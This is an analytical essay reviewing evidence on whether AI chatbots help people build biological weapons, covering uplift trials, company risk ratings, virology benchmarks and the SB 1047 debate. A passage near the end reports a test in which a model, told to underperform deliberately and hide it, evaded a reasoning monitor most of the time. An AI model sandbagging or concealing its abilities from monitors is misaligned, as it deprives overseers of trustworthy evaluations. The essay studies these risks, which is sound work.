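Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible, and that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. These limits matter a lot when the main evidence is a null result from a small trial. If a larger trial later finds a danger, the maker of a closed model can still improve the model's refusals or withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, warned that there may be little anyone can do about a dangerous capability in a tool that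 is already public.

The choice of baseline also became harder to interpret as models improved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how, by November 2026, the developer Reflection was measuring the marginal risk of releasing its model Beam by comparing it with another company's model, Kimi K3. That makes sense if attackers can already use Kimi K3, but it is another form of the "boiling frog" problem because it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the web.

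### The US government's report on open weights

On 30 July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the report on open-weight models that President Biden's executive order had requested. NTIA also based its analysis on marginal risk. In *Public Safety*, the report's chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, the agency wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift on these tasks relative to open source information resources on the Internet", referring to the tasks involved in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

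This claim went beyond the evidence. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had cited RAND and written, more accurately, that the difference between what people could get from open models and what they could find elsewhere "remains unclear". NTIA's footnote to the stronger claim cites no uplift trial, but gives a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

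NTIA added that future models might pose a risk, especially if developers trained them on confidential weapons-related data or if they "significantly improve in multi-step reasoning". NTIA (2024) called for "monitoring, but not mandating restrictions", in the words of its fact sheet's title. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government was to measure how far open models lagged behind the best closed ones, develop benchmarks and definitions for deciding when to act, and keep the option of restricting access.

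NTIA used the null result sensibly, letting it guide a decision about the models of the day and proposing a way to notice when it no longer applied. Measuring the lag between closed and open models was especially practical, because if researchers found that a closed model gave novices substantial help, officials would know roughly how long they had before anyone could download an equally capable one.

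But NTIA didn't say how much help would be too much, and OpenAI's framework had the same gap. NTIA's phrase about multi-step reasoning could have described o1, which OpenAI released about six weeks later, in September. Because NTIA attached no score to the phrase, nobody could say whether o1 had met the condition.

### Meta's test of Llama 3

Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in the same month as NTIA's report. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 and tools for searching the web, reading documents and running code, as well as a preloaded library of hundreds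 of relevant papers.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operations scored four stages of each plan, from acquiring an agent to delivering it, on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of success. Meta combined the scores and found "no significant uplift", either overall or when it analysed the two model sizes or the biological and chemical scenarios separately. After discussing the results with specialists, Meta judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

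The design of Meta's trial had some strengths. Meta tested Llama 3 with useful tools rather than on its own, and it recruited people without training. Most of the warnings were about this group, and RAND had no internet-only comparison for it.

However, Meta reported almost none of the figures readers need to judge the result. It didn't give the number of teams, average scores or p-values, so readers can't tell whether teams with Llama 3 did slightly better or slightly worse. Meta wrote that a power analysis had shown its sample to be large enough, but didn't say how large an effect the study could detect. The results for separate models and scenarios add little reassurance, because splitting a sample lowers statistical power.

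Secrecy can't explain the missing number of teams, because the same paper reports that 62 volunteers, half experts and half novices, took part in a similar test of help with cyberattacks.

Meta also didn't say whether the teams used a version of Llama 3 without refusals. This is probably the most important detail for an open-weight model. Outside developers had already removed the refusals from Llama 2, so an attacker could expect to find or make a similar version of Llama 3. If Meta's teams used the model with refusals, the trial is weak evidence about what people could do with it after release.

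### Whether the warnings had been exaggerated

In April 2024, ITIF wrote that letting "the alarmist dust" settle had revealed "a brittle consensus" that gave way to a more nuanced view. It added that banning open models would have been "a severe overreaction".

Critics could fairly accuse the MIT classroom paper of exaggeration, but readers could see the problem from its design before RAND or OpenAI published their null results. Those results don't contradict Amodei's full testimony or *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the policy paper that 1a3orn had criticised. The paper's stated focus was on "forthcoming models that may take us into a zone of high risk".

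ITIF was also wrong to suggest that experts in general were no longer concerned. The January studies had given critics better evidence, but some of the most prominent people behind the warnings had not changed their minds. In the summer of 2024, Esvelt still said he expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.

The fullest review of the evidence, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, appeared in December 2024. Aidan Peppin and 12 co-authors asked whether the theories of how AI could increase biological risk were sound and whether researchers had good ways to test them. They looked at chatbots and at specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold, and concluded that popular concerns "are not supported by the available scientific evidence".

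For chatbots, the review compared four studies: the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's and OpenAI's trials, and a test of Anthropic's Claude 3. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without fully describing its methods or saying whether the result was statistically significant. The review noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of the studies, which is a good reason for other teams to repeat them.

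Peppin and colleagues slightly overstated their evidence. They wrote in the caption to their comparison table that every study with an internet-only baseline found "a non-significant increase in risk". But RAND's teams with a model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and the same table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

Three of the 13 authors, including Peppin, worked for the AI developer Cohere or its research arm, and another worked for Mistral AI. Both companies release the weights of some of their models, so they had a stake in how governments regulated such models. The other authors came from universities and from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Kapoor and Bommasani also co-wrote the earlier paper on open models, so the two papers should not count as independent assessments. The earlier paper's other authors included people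 at Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Like the shared funding that 1a3orn found among the warnings' supporters, these ties are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't refute them.

### The call for better tests

The review's most useful proposal is "whole-chain" analysis, in which researchers study how a model affects every stage of an attack, including getting materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the agent. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that had linked better information to success at any later stage. They also asked for clear control groups, realistic conditions and a precise account of which model would help which attacker.

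People who gave warnings could accept all of this, but the proposal is harder to use as a policy standard. Nobody can ethically run a trial that covers every stage of building a biological weapon. Researchers have to test harmless stand-ins for separate stages and judge how the results fit together, so governments can't get complete evidence before setting policy.

Progress on methods was also slow. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found few standard tests, which made marginal risk hard to measure. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* still listed the lack of well-defined criteria for uplift as a limitation of the early studies. It proposed several criteria, including that test scenarios involve at least 100 casualties.

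Peppin and colleagues illustrated the obstacles to an attack by citing estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If that is right, most people who ask a chatbot for help will still fail. But a model that raised another 30,000 people to that level, fewer than four in every million worldwide, would double the number who could carry out an attack. A trial with a few dozen or even a few hundred participants could easily miss an effect that rare.

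### From current models to later ones

Few critics said outright that later models would add little. Peppin and colleagues wrote that their review drew no conclusions about later models, that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible". They mentioned that OpenAI had already found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI considered the risk limited because novices would still lack laboratory skills.

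These critics were less cautious when they advised governments to concentrate on models made for biology instead of all general-purpose ones. They wrote that language models were unlikely to be a risk if they lacked specialised biological data or abilities and couldn't affect other stages of an attack. No uplift trial had compared models with different amounts of biological training, so the advice depended on an extra assumption, that a model wouldn't become dangerously good at biology just by becoming better in general.

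Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open models on a different premise in July 2024. He wrote that the models "are trained by information that's already on the internet", so people should start by asking whether a model could do more harm than a quick Google search. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* said his arguments seemed sound enough "today". Comparing a model with Google is the right way to test it, but training on public information doesn't determine the result. The model may still be useful as a tutor, as The Decoder had pointed out in 2023 when it reported on the Llama 2 exercise.

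Critics also argued that attackers mainly lack hands-on skill, and that a chatbot can't supply it. This was their best reason to expect little from later models, and it came from the history of weapons programmes, not from the January studies. The first large-scale test of this argument was a laboratory trial published in 2026.

The main reply at the time was that models were improving quickly. An expert who had tested one of them intensively said that the tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". This was one person's impression and no substitute for a trial, but it did address change over time, which RAND and OpenAI had not measured. Their trials differed too much in design for the two results to show a trend.

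### The fight over SB 1047

That quotation appeared in a letter by Scott Wiener, a California state senator, defending his bill SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether such a model could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm.

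Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited Kapoor and colleagues, and this fairly described the research. But she also called the risks "hypothetical" and contrasted them with "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, although the paper she cited had found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to settle the question either way.

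Lofgren also cited NTIA's advice against restricting open models. SB 1047 would not have banned them, but she expected developers to stop releasing weights if they could be held liable for what others did with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's view that the bill didn't unduly burden open models. He pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

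Wiener answered Lofgren four days later. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he called the risks "severe and very tangible" and said there was "substantial evidence" for them. He cited press reports, Esvelt's prediction, Amodei's testimony and OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. He didn't mention the best available experiments, which were OpenAI's own trial from January 2024 and RAND's. Lofgren's letter didn't name them either, though both reports she cited drew on them.

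Other opponents also objected to the lack of evidence. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that members of Congress had criticised the bill for focusing on the most extreme harms while methods for understanding AI were still at an early stage. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and argued that model weights released in another state would reach California anyway.

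Controlling physical tools fits 1a3orn's blocker principle, but a government can control those tools and also require developers to test their models. The point about other states is a good objection to a state law, and would still be one if uplift were large.

Eight business and policy groups made the least careful version of this argument in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a model to cause mass casualties. Such attacks are so rare that the absence of one is very weak evidence. The groups also cited research saying that language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat. That research concerns whether a model could become dangerous by itself. It doesn't address the risk from a person who uses a chatbot to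 plan an attack, or from a new model that its developer has trained to do more.

The null results weakened the case for some rules more than others. A ban on open weights would have major drawbacks even if the danger never appeared, so its supporters needed strong evidence. Much weaker evidence could justify requiring tests, since a trial like OpenAI's would have cost little compared with training a $100 million model. Null results for 2023 models were also a poor reason not to test 2025 models, and if the later models still gave no meaningful help, the tests would help to show it.

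Lofgren objected more convincingly that no standard tests existed, so a developer couldn't be confident it had complied. The dispute over how to analyse OpenAI's trial supports her point. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published detailed draft guidance, and that if legislators waited for complete clarity, they would "never enact any legislation at all". Legislators could have avoided part of the problem by requiring developers to publish their methods and results without setting a pass mark.

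Critics of early regulation also needed to show that acting too soon would do more harm than acting too late. A proposal on the website of the research group Stanford RegLab stated this premise, warning that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. The concern is reasonable, but no uplift trial can settle it, because it depends on how much harm the law would do and how bad an attack could be.

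Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but also that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main objections were that the bill ignored how people used a model and covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He didn't mention biological weapons or any uplift study, so the veto is poor evidence that the null results had persuaded him. Lofgren praised the decision in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) and repeated that rules for AI should rest on "empirical data".

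Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In their 2025 report, as quoted in a California State Senate press release, the experts wrote that evidence of models contributing to CBRN weapons risks from novices "has grown", even since their draft that March. They cited the AI companies' own reports, which they said showed "concerning capability jumps".

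## How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their claims as models improved

The company reports that impressed California's experts differed from earlier ones in both wording and content. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological risk as low. By July 2025, it was treating a new product as if it could help novices create biological weapons, though it admitted that it had no firm proof. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies had moved from mostly asking whether they could show that a model helped to asking whether they could show that it didn't.

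### OpenAI's rating rises from low to high

OpenAI first raised its rating in September 2024, when it rated o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, as "medium". It chose that rating because the model could help experts with planning, which Peppin and colleagues later mentioned in their review.

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its framework and kept only two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the work without a person. OpenAI also specified that the help must go beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. In principle, this solves the "boiling frog" problem, because the baseline no longer rises with each new chatbot. But most of the tests OpenAI later used compare a model's answers with experts'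 answers and include no novices, whether using 2021 tools or newer ones.

OpenAI first used the High rating in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the company's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together push a model past it.

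The evidence was mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than any earlier OpenAI model but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile score among scientists, but not the score they would have earned together if the most common answer to each question had been used. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be particularly useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

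Unlike OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, none of the seven kinds of evaluation it listed compared a group with the model to a group without it. The company may well have been right to act without such a comparison, since trials are slow, but it based the High rating on test scores and expert opinion, which did not establish that the model gave people uplift.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic ran a trial. Its policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Level 3 is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a biological weapon. In March 2025, the company had reported that its model at the time gave novices some help with attack plans, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

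In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. This 2.53-fold uplift made the company cautious. It considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that five or more would add significantly to the risk.

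Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. True averages of 30% and 60% would give a ratio of two, while 18% and 68% would give a ratio of nearly four. Both pairs are well within the margins, so the trial couldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. Anthropic was right to respond with its level 3 protections.

Anthropic could not have observed a fivefold uplift, its upper limit, however dangerous Opus 4 was. With the internet group scoring 25%, even a perfect score for everyone using the model would give a ratio of only four. A limit expressed as a difference, or as the share of people who produce a workable plan, would have avoided this problem. Still, naming numbers was better than using phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", because it gave outsiders something definite to dispute.

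### A claim about the evidence

Saying that a model helps attackers is a claim about the model, while saying that this cannot be ruled out is a claim about the company's evidence. A poor trial makes the second claim easier to support. If Anthropic had tested only three people in each group, it would have been even less able to rule out a dangerous amount of help from Opus 4. With groups ten times larger than the ones it used, the margins would have shrunk to about four points, and the trial might have settled the question.

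Taking precautions until trials rule out a risk works well as a rule for releasing products, because the expense gives a company a reason to run better trials, but it works less well as a public warning. People can't tell whether the company found that its model helps a lot with building biological weapons or just did too little testing.

The change also makes it harder to compare statements from different years. OpenAI's GPT-4 data were probably consistent with a gain for experts of nearly two points on a ten-point scale. If OpenAI had asked in January 2024 whether these data ruled out a worrying gain, the answer might have been no, and the headlines would have been very different. Part of the apparent jump between 2024 and 2025 therefore comes from asking a new question, and the rest comes from better models.

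### Trials with experts

Anthropic also ran a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, with biologists who had doctorates. On a written task about reconstructing a virus, experts with the model scored 1.97 times as high as experts with only the internet. The experts using Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people using earlier models, but their remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable.

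In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 experts. Those with access to the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The result is much clearer evidence of help for experts than OpenAI had in 2024, but it doesn't show how much the model could help novices.

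The uplift ratio fell from 2.53 to 1.97 in the trials of the older Opus models, and to about 1.7 in the Mythos Preview trial, although the models became much more capable. The lower ratio doesn't mean Mythos Preview helped less, because the participants and tasks differed, and a group that starts at 0.37 can't improve more than 2.7-fold even with perfect scores.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

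In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, beating 94% of the expert virologists who took it. The experts averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialisms. SecureBio helped to create the test, which measures what a model can do on its own. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions, which ask how to fix problems in virology experiments, sometimes with the help of an image. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

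This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models merely repeat what is easy to find online, since experts with web access did much worse. It also weakens the claim that chatbots can't acquire troubleshooting knowledge. Models have since improved further. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on both the original test and a revised version that makes shortcuts harder.

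But a high score doesn't show that a novice could use the knowledge. The person who writes a test question has already noticed what went wrong and decided which details matter, whereas a novice has to do both at the bench before asking anything. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models from mid-2025 frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a laboratory trial, although o3 had beaten most of the virologists by then.

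Beating the average expert is also a poor way to separate ratings. On a set of SecureBio's virology questions that OpenAI reported on in July 2025, every model tested scored above the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's ratings for its newest models still depend mainly on tests of this kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports four tests of the skills that OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack. The company trains its models to refuse some biology questions, so it also calculates an upper limit on their scores by counting refusals as correct answers.

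| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI gave it credit for 16 questions, out of 60, that it had refused or not fully answered. This scoring is cautious, because someone might get past the refusals, but it can also make a model appear more dangerous when its maker has trained it to refuse more. OpenAI noted that some reported scores had jumped for this reason and warned readers not to take the jumps as gains in ability.

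The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary too. Three are supposed to mark the 80th percentile of experts, while the tacit-knowledge threshold is the higher score for the experts' most common answers. In 2025, OpenAI described the 54% threshold for published protocols as the experts' consensus score, but in 2026 it described the same figure as their 80th percentile. One of these descriptions is probably a mistake. This doesn't affect the result for GPT-6 Astra, which scored below 54%, but a similar mistake could change the result for a model closer to the threshold.

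OpenAI concluded that it should treat GPT-6 Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that further laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". GPT-6 Astra's biology rating was therefore still provisional, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI left out this qualification in the card's overview of its risk assessments and wrote that the model reaches the High level, so someone who read only the overview would think the rating was a finding rather than a precaution.

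OpenAI resolved a similar doubt about hacking much faster. In August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, and by early September it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking. Testers can let a model attack real software and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can test a biological weapon that way, so doubts about a model's biological capabilities can last much longer.

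OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and, in the accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), rated it High in biology again. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such documents in detail, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that scores had slipped slightly on the tests for the High level and risen slightly overall on those for the Critical level. He thought the model probably didn't deserve a Critical rating but wasn't confident of that.

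OpenAI also let two leading experts in pandemic science try to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model without biological safeguards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is some reassurance about the Critical level, but it has little bearing on the High level, because a novice copying a known threat doesn't need a creative idea.

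### Anthropic drops one doubt and keeps another

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. By then, it was using two biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. The company judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities, which means that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic had been unable to rule out a similar ability in Opus 4, but now it said that the model could help. This was a proper warning again, and a good enough trial could contradict it.

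Anthropic then became unsure whether its models had reached a higher threshold, CB-2, at which a model could substitute for the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. For the CB-2 assessment, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios with 16 participants each, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic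 also described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model hadn't reached CB-2 but called such decisions "a function of vibes". He argued that the company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up, and then decides whether they have gone up enough. He wanted to know what number would have changed the decision. The complaint is fair and applies equally to OpenAI's 2023 framework. The 15-day figure is also an estimate by graders. A team working without the model would have provided a real comparison, though this would have taken a lot of experts' time.

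Companies can also change their thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Revision is sometimes sensible because early definitions were vague. But outsiders comparing this year's rating with last year's have to check whether the definition has changed.

A rating also matters only if the promised safeguards are working. That same month, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed an 11-month gap in its filters and downgraded a verdict it had issued in February. A week earlier, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that Anthropic was cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless questions were setting them off, while still blocking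 fields such as virology. Loosening the blocks is easy to defend, but the gap is more damaging to Anthropic's credibility, because people who hear that a model is dangerous enough to need filters will expect the filters to be on.

### Private tests and small groups

Most of this evidence comes from tests that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI hasn't published its tacit-knowledge questions, and it kept the details of the two pandemic experts' work within the testing group. Besides improving security, secrecy helps keep the tests valid, because a published test may end up in a model's training data, and a model with web access can look up the answers.

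The groups of human participants are small. OpenAI's human scores on questions about errors in protocols come from 19 scientists for published protocols and 12 for unpublished ones, and the human scores on the Virology Capabilities Test come from 36 virologists. A threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the two or three highest scorers, so a different dozen could easily have moved it by several points. Anthropic's Opus 4 trial was even smaller. Most of these samples would be too small to show that a model is safe, and they are hardly better for showing that it is dangerous.

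A few organisations also do much of the testing. Gryphon Scientific, which wrote the tasks for the GPT-4 trial, helped to create the tacit-knowledge test. SecureBio, whose staff included people who co-wrote the MIT classroom paper, helped to create the virology test and examines OpenAI's models before release. SecureBio has nevertheless shown that outside testers are useful. It found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate filters turned off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

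It is harder to tell whether the scores reflect what people could do in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, acknowledged that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss. When evaluating GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tried a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work, but it hadn't yet decided what result would be worrying.

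Models may also become harder to test. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. The model was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it holds back in biology tests. But a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and companies may find it even harder to rule one out.

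### Amodei's history of the argument

In January 2026, Amodei gave his own account of the debate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that sceptics in 2023 said all the necessary information was on Google. According to Amodei, this was never true, and by the end of that year models were "clearly" providing information for some steps that Google could not. The sceptics then "retreated" to the objection that models weren't useful from end to end. By mid-2025, he wrote, Anthropic's measurements showed that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

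Some sceptics may have retreated from the Google objection to the end-to-end objection, but the second is older than chatbots. Ouagrham-Gormley had been writing about tacit knowledge since at least 2014. When 1a3orn made the Google objection in autumn 2023, the same essay also argued that information might not be what holds attackers back. Not everyone abandoned the Google objection, and Zuckerberg was still comparing models with a Google search in July 2024. Describing sceptics in general as retreating suggests that they were inventing excuses as the evidence turned against them.

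The public record doesn't support the word "clearly" either. In July 2023, Anthropic thought the effect was probably small, and it had not yet compared its model with a search engine. RAND's researchers checked troubling answers from two models available that summer and found them no more harmful than material already online. The best evidence for Amodei's claim is the gain among experts in OpenAI's study, which was not statistically significant after OpenAI's correction. In 2024, Anthropic still described the uplift from Claude 3 as minor.

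Amodei's claim is narrower than a claim of uplift, though. It would be true for a given step if the model gave one correct answer that no search could find, even if the average user gained nothing. Anthropic may well have had such answers. Its testers included specialists who knew what was and wasn't in the literature, and Casagrande said in December 2023 that his firm's work with developers included controlled experiments. So the claim is plausible, but Anthropic has published nothing that would let outsiders confirm it.

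Amodei's phrase about doubling or tripling the likelihood of success goes beyond the trials Anthropic had reported. In the Opus 4 trial, people with the model got about two and a half times as many marks for a written plan as people without it. That doesn't make their plans two and a half times as likely to work, because a plan with one fatal mistake may have almost no chance of success whether it scores 25% or 63%. Amodei hedged the sentence with "may" and "perhaps", but a reader would naturally take it to be about completed weapons.

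Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei wrote that models were "likely now approaching" the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process. He was halfway through the period he had given the Senate, and he didn't claim that his forecast had come true. He also distinguished ability from intent more clearly than he had in 2023. He thought the best objection was that people capable of such an attack might not want to carry one out, or might lack the patience for months of work. He thought attacks probably wouldn't happen as soon as they became widely possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major one over a few years.

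Anthropic also spent more on safeguards than a company would need to if it only wanted to make its products sound powerful. Amodei said the filters that block biological weapons content made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and he worried that competitors might drop theirs to save money.

Amodei answered the end-to-end objection by arguing that a chatbot could act like technical support, guiding a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and helping whenever something went wrong. This argument is better than the one about Google because it addresses the know-how that written protocols leave out. But test questions can't settle whether it is right, because it is a claim about what novices can do in a laboratory. Amodei cited no laboratory trial, but Hong and colleagues published one the following month.

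## The two large novice trials published in February 2026

On 18 February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that very few novices in their laboratory trial completed the main tasks, and that novices with language models did so no more often than those with only the web. Eight days later, Zhang and colleagues reported that novices who solved biology problems at a computer did several times better with models. In November, a second look at the laboratory records showed that the obvious explanation for the difference, that models can supply knowledge but not manual skill, was at best partly right.

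### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous content.

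Participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three "core" tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the main stages of building a virus from scratch. The other two tasks were a warm-up in handling tiny amounts of liquid and a measurement exercise. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

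Some of these conditions were easier than a real attacker's. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the core tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. Other conditions were harder, because nobody could study between sessions, ask for advice on a forum or continue after the eighth week.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Its members benefit from a null result, but the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and settled their analysis before they learned who was in which group, which left little room for a funder to influence the result.

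### Four people against five

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.759 on a one-sided test, which is far from statistically significant. If one more person with a model had finished and one fewer without, the group with models would have had the higher rate.

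| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. The difference in success rates just missed significance (p = 0.059), but the group with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This is the trial's best evidence of uplift, but it isn't strong. The researchers tested four tasks separately, and correcting for four tests would have made the difference non-significant. Even that correction would have been far milder than OpenAI's, which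 was for 50 tests.

They also divided the tasks into smaller steps. On 21 of the 22 steps, or 16 of 17 by the count in Active Site's own summary, the group with models had a higher completion rate than the other group. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear because the steps are closely linked. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few extra people who start well can raise the figures for several steps. Treating the steps as independent would be a mistake, similar to the one Marcus made when he compared OpenAI's five tasks to five coins. Hong and colleagues avoided it by analysing how far each person got. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

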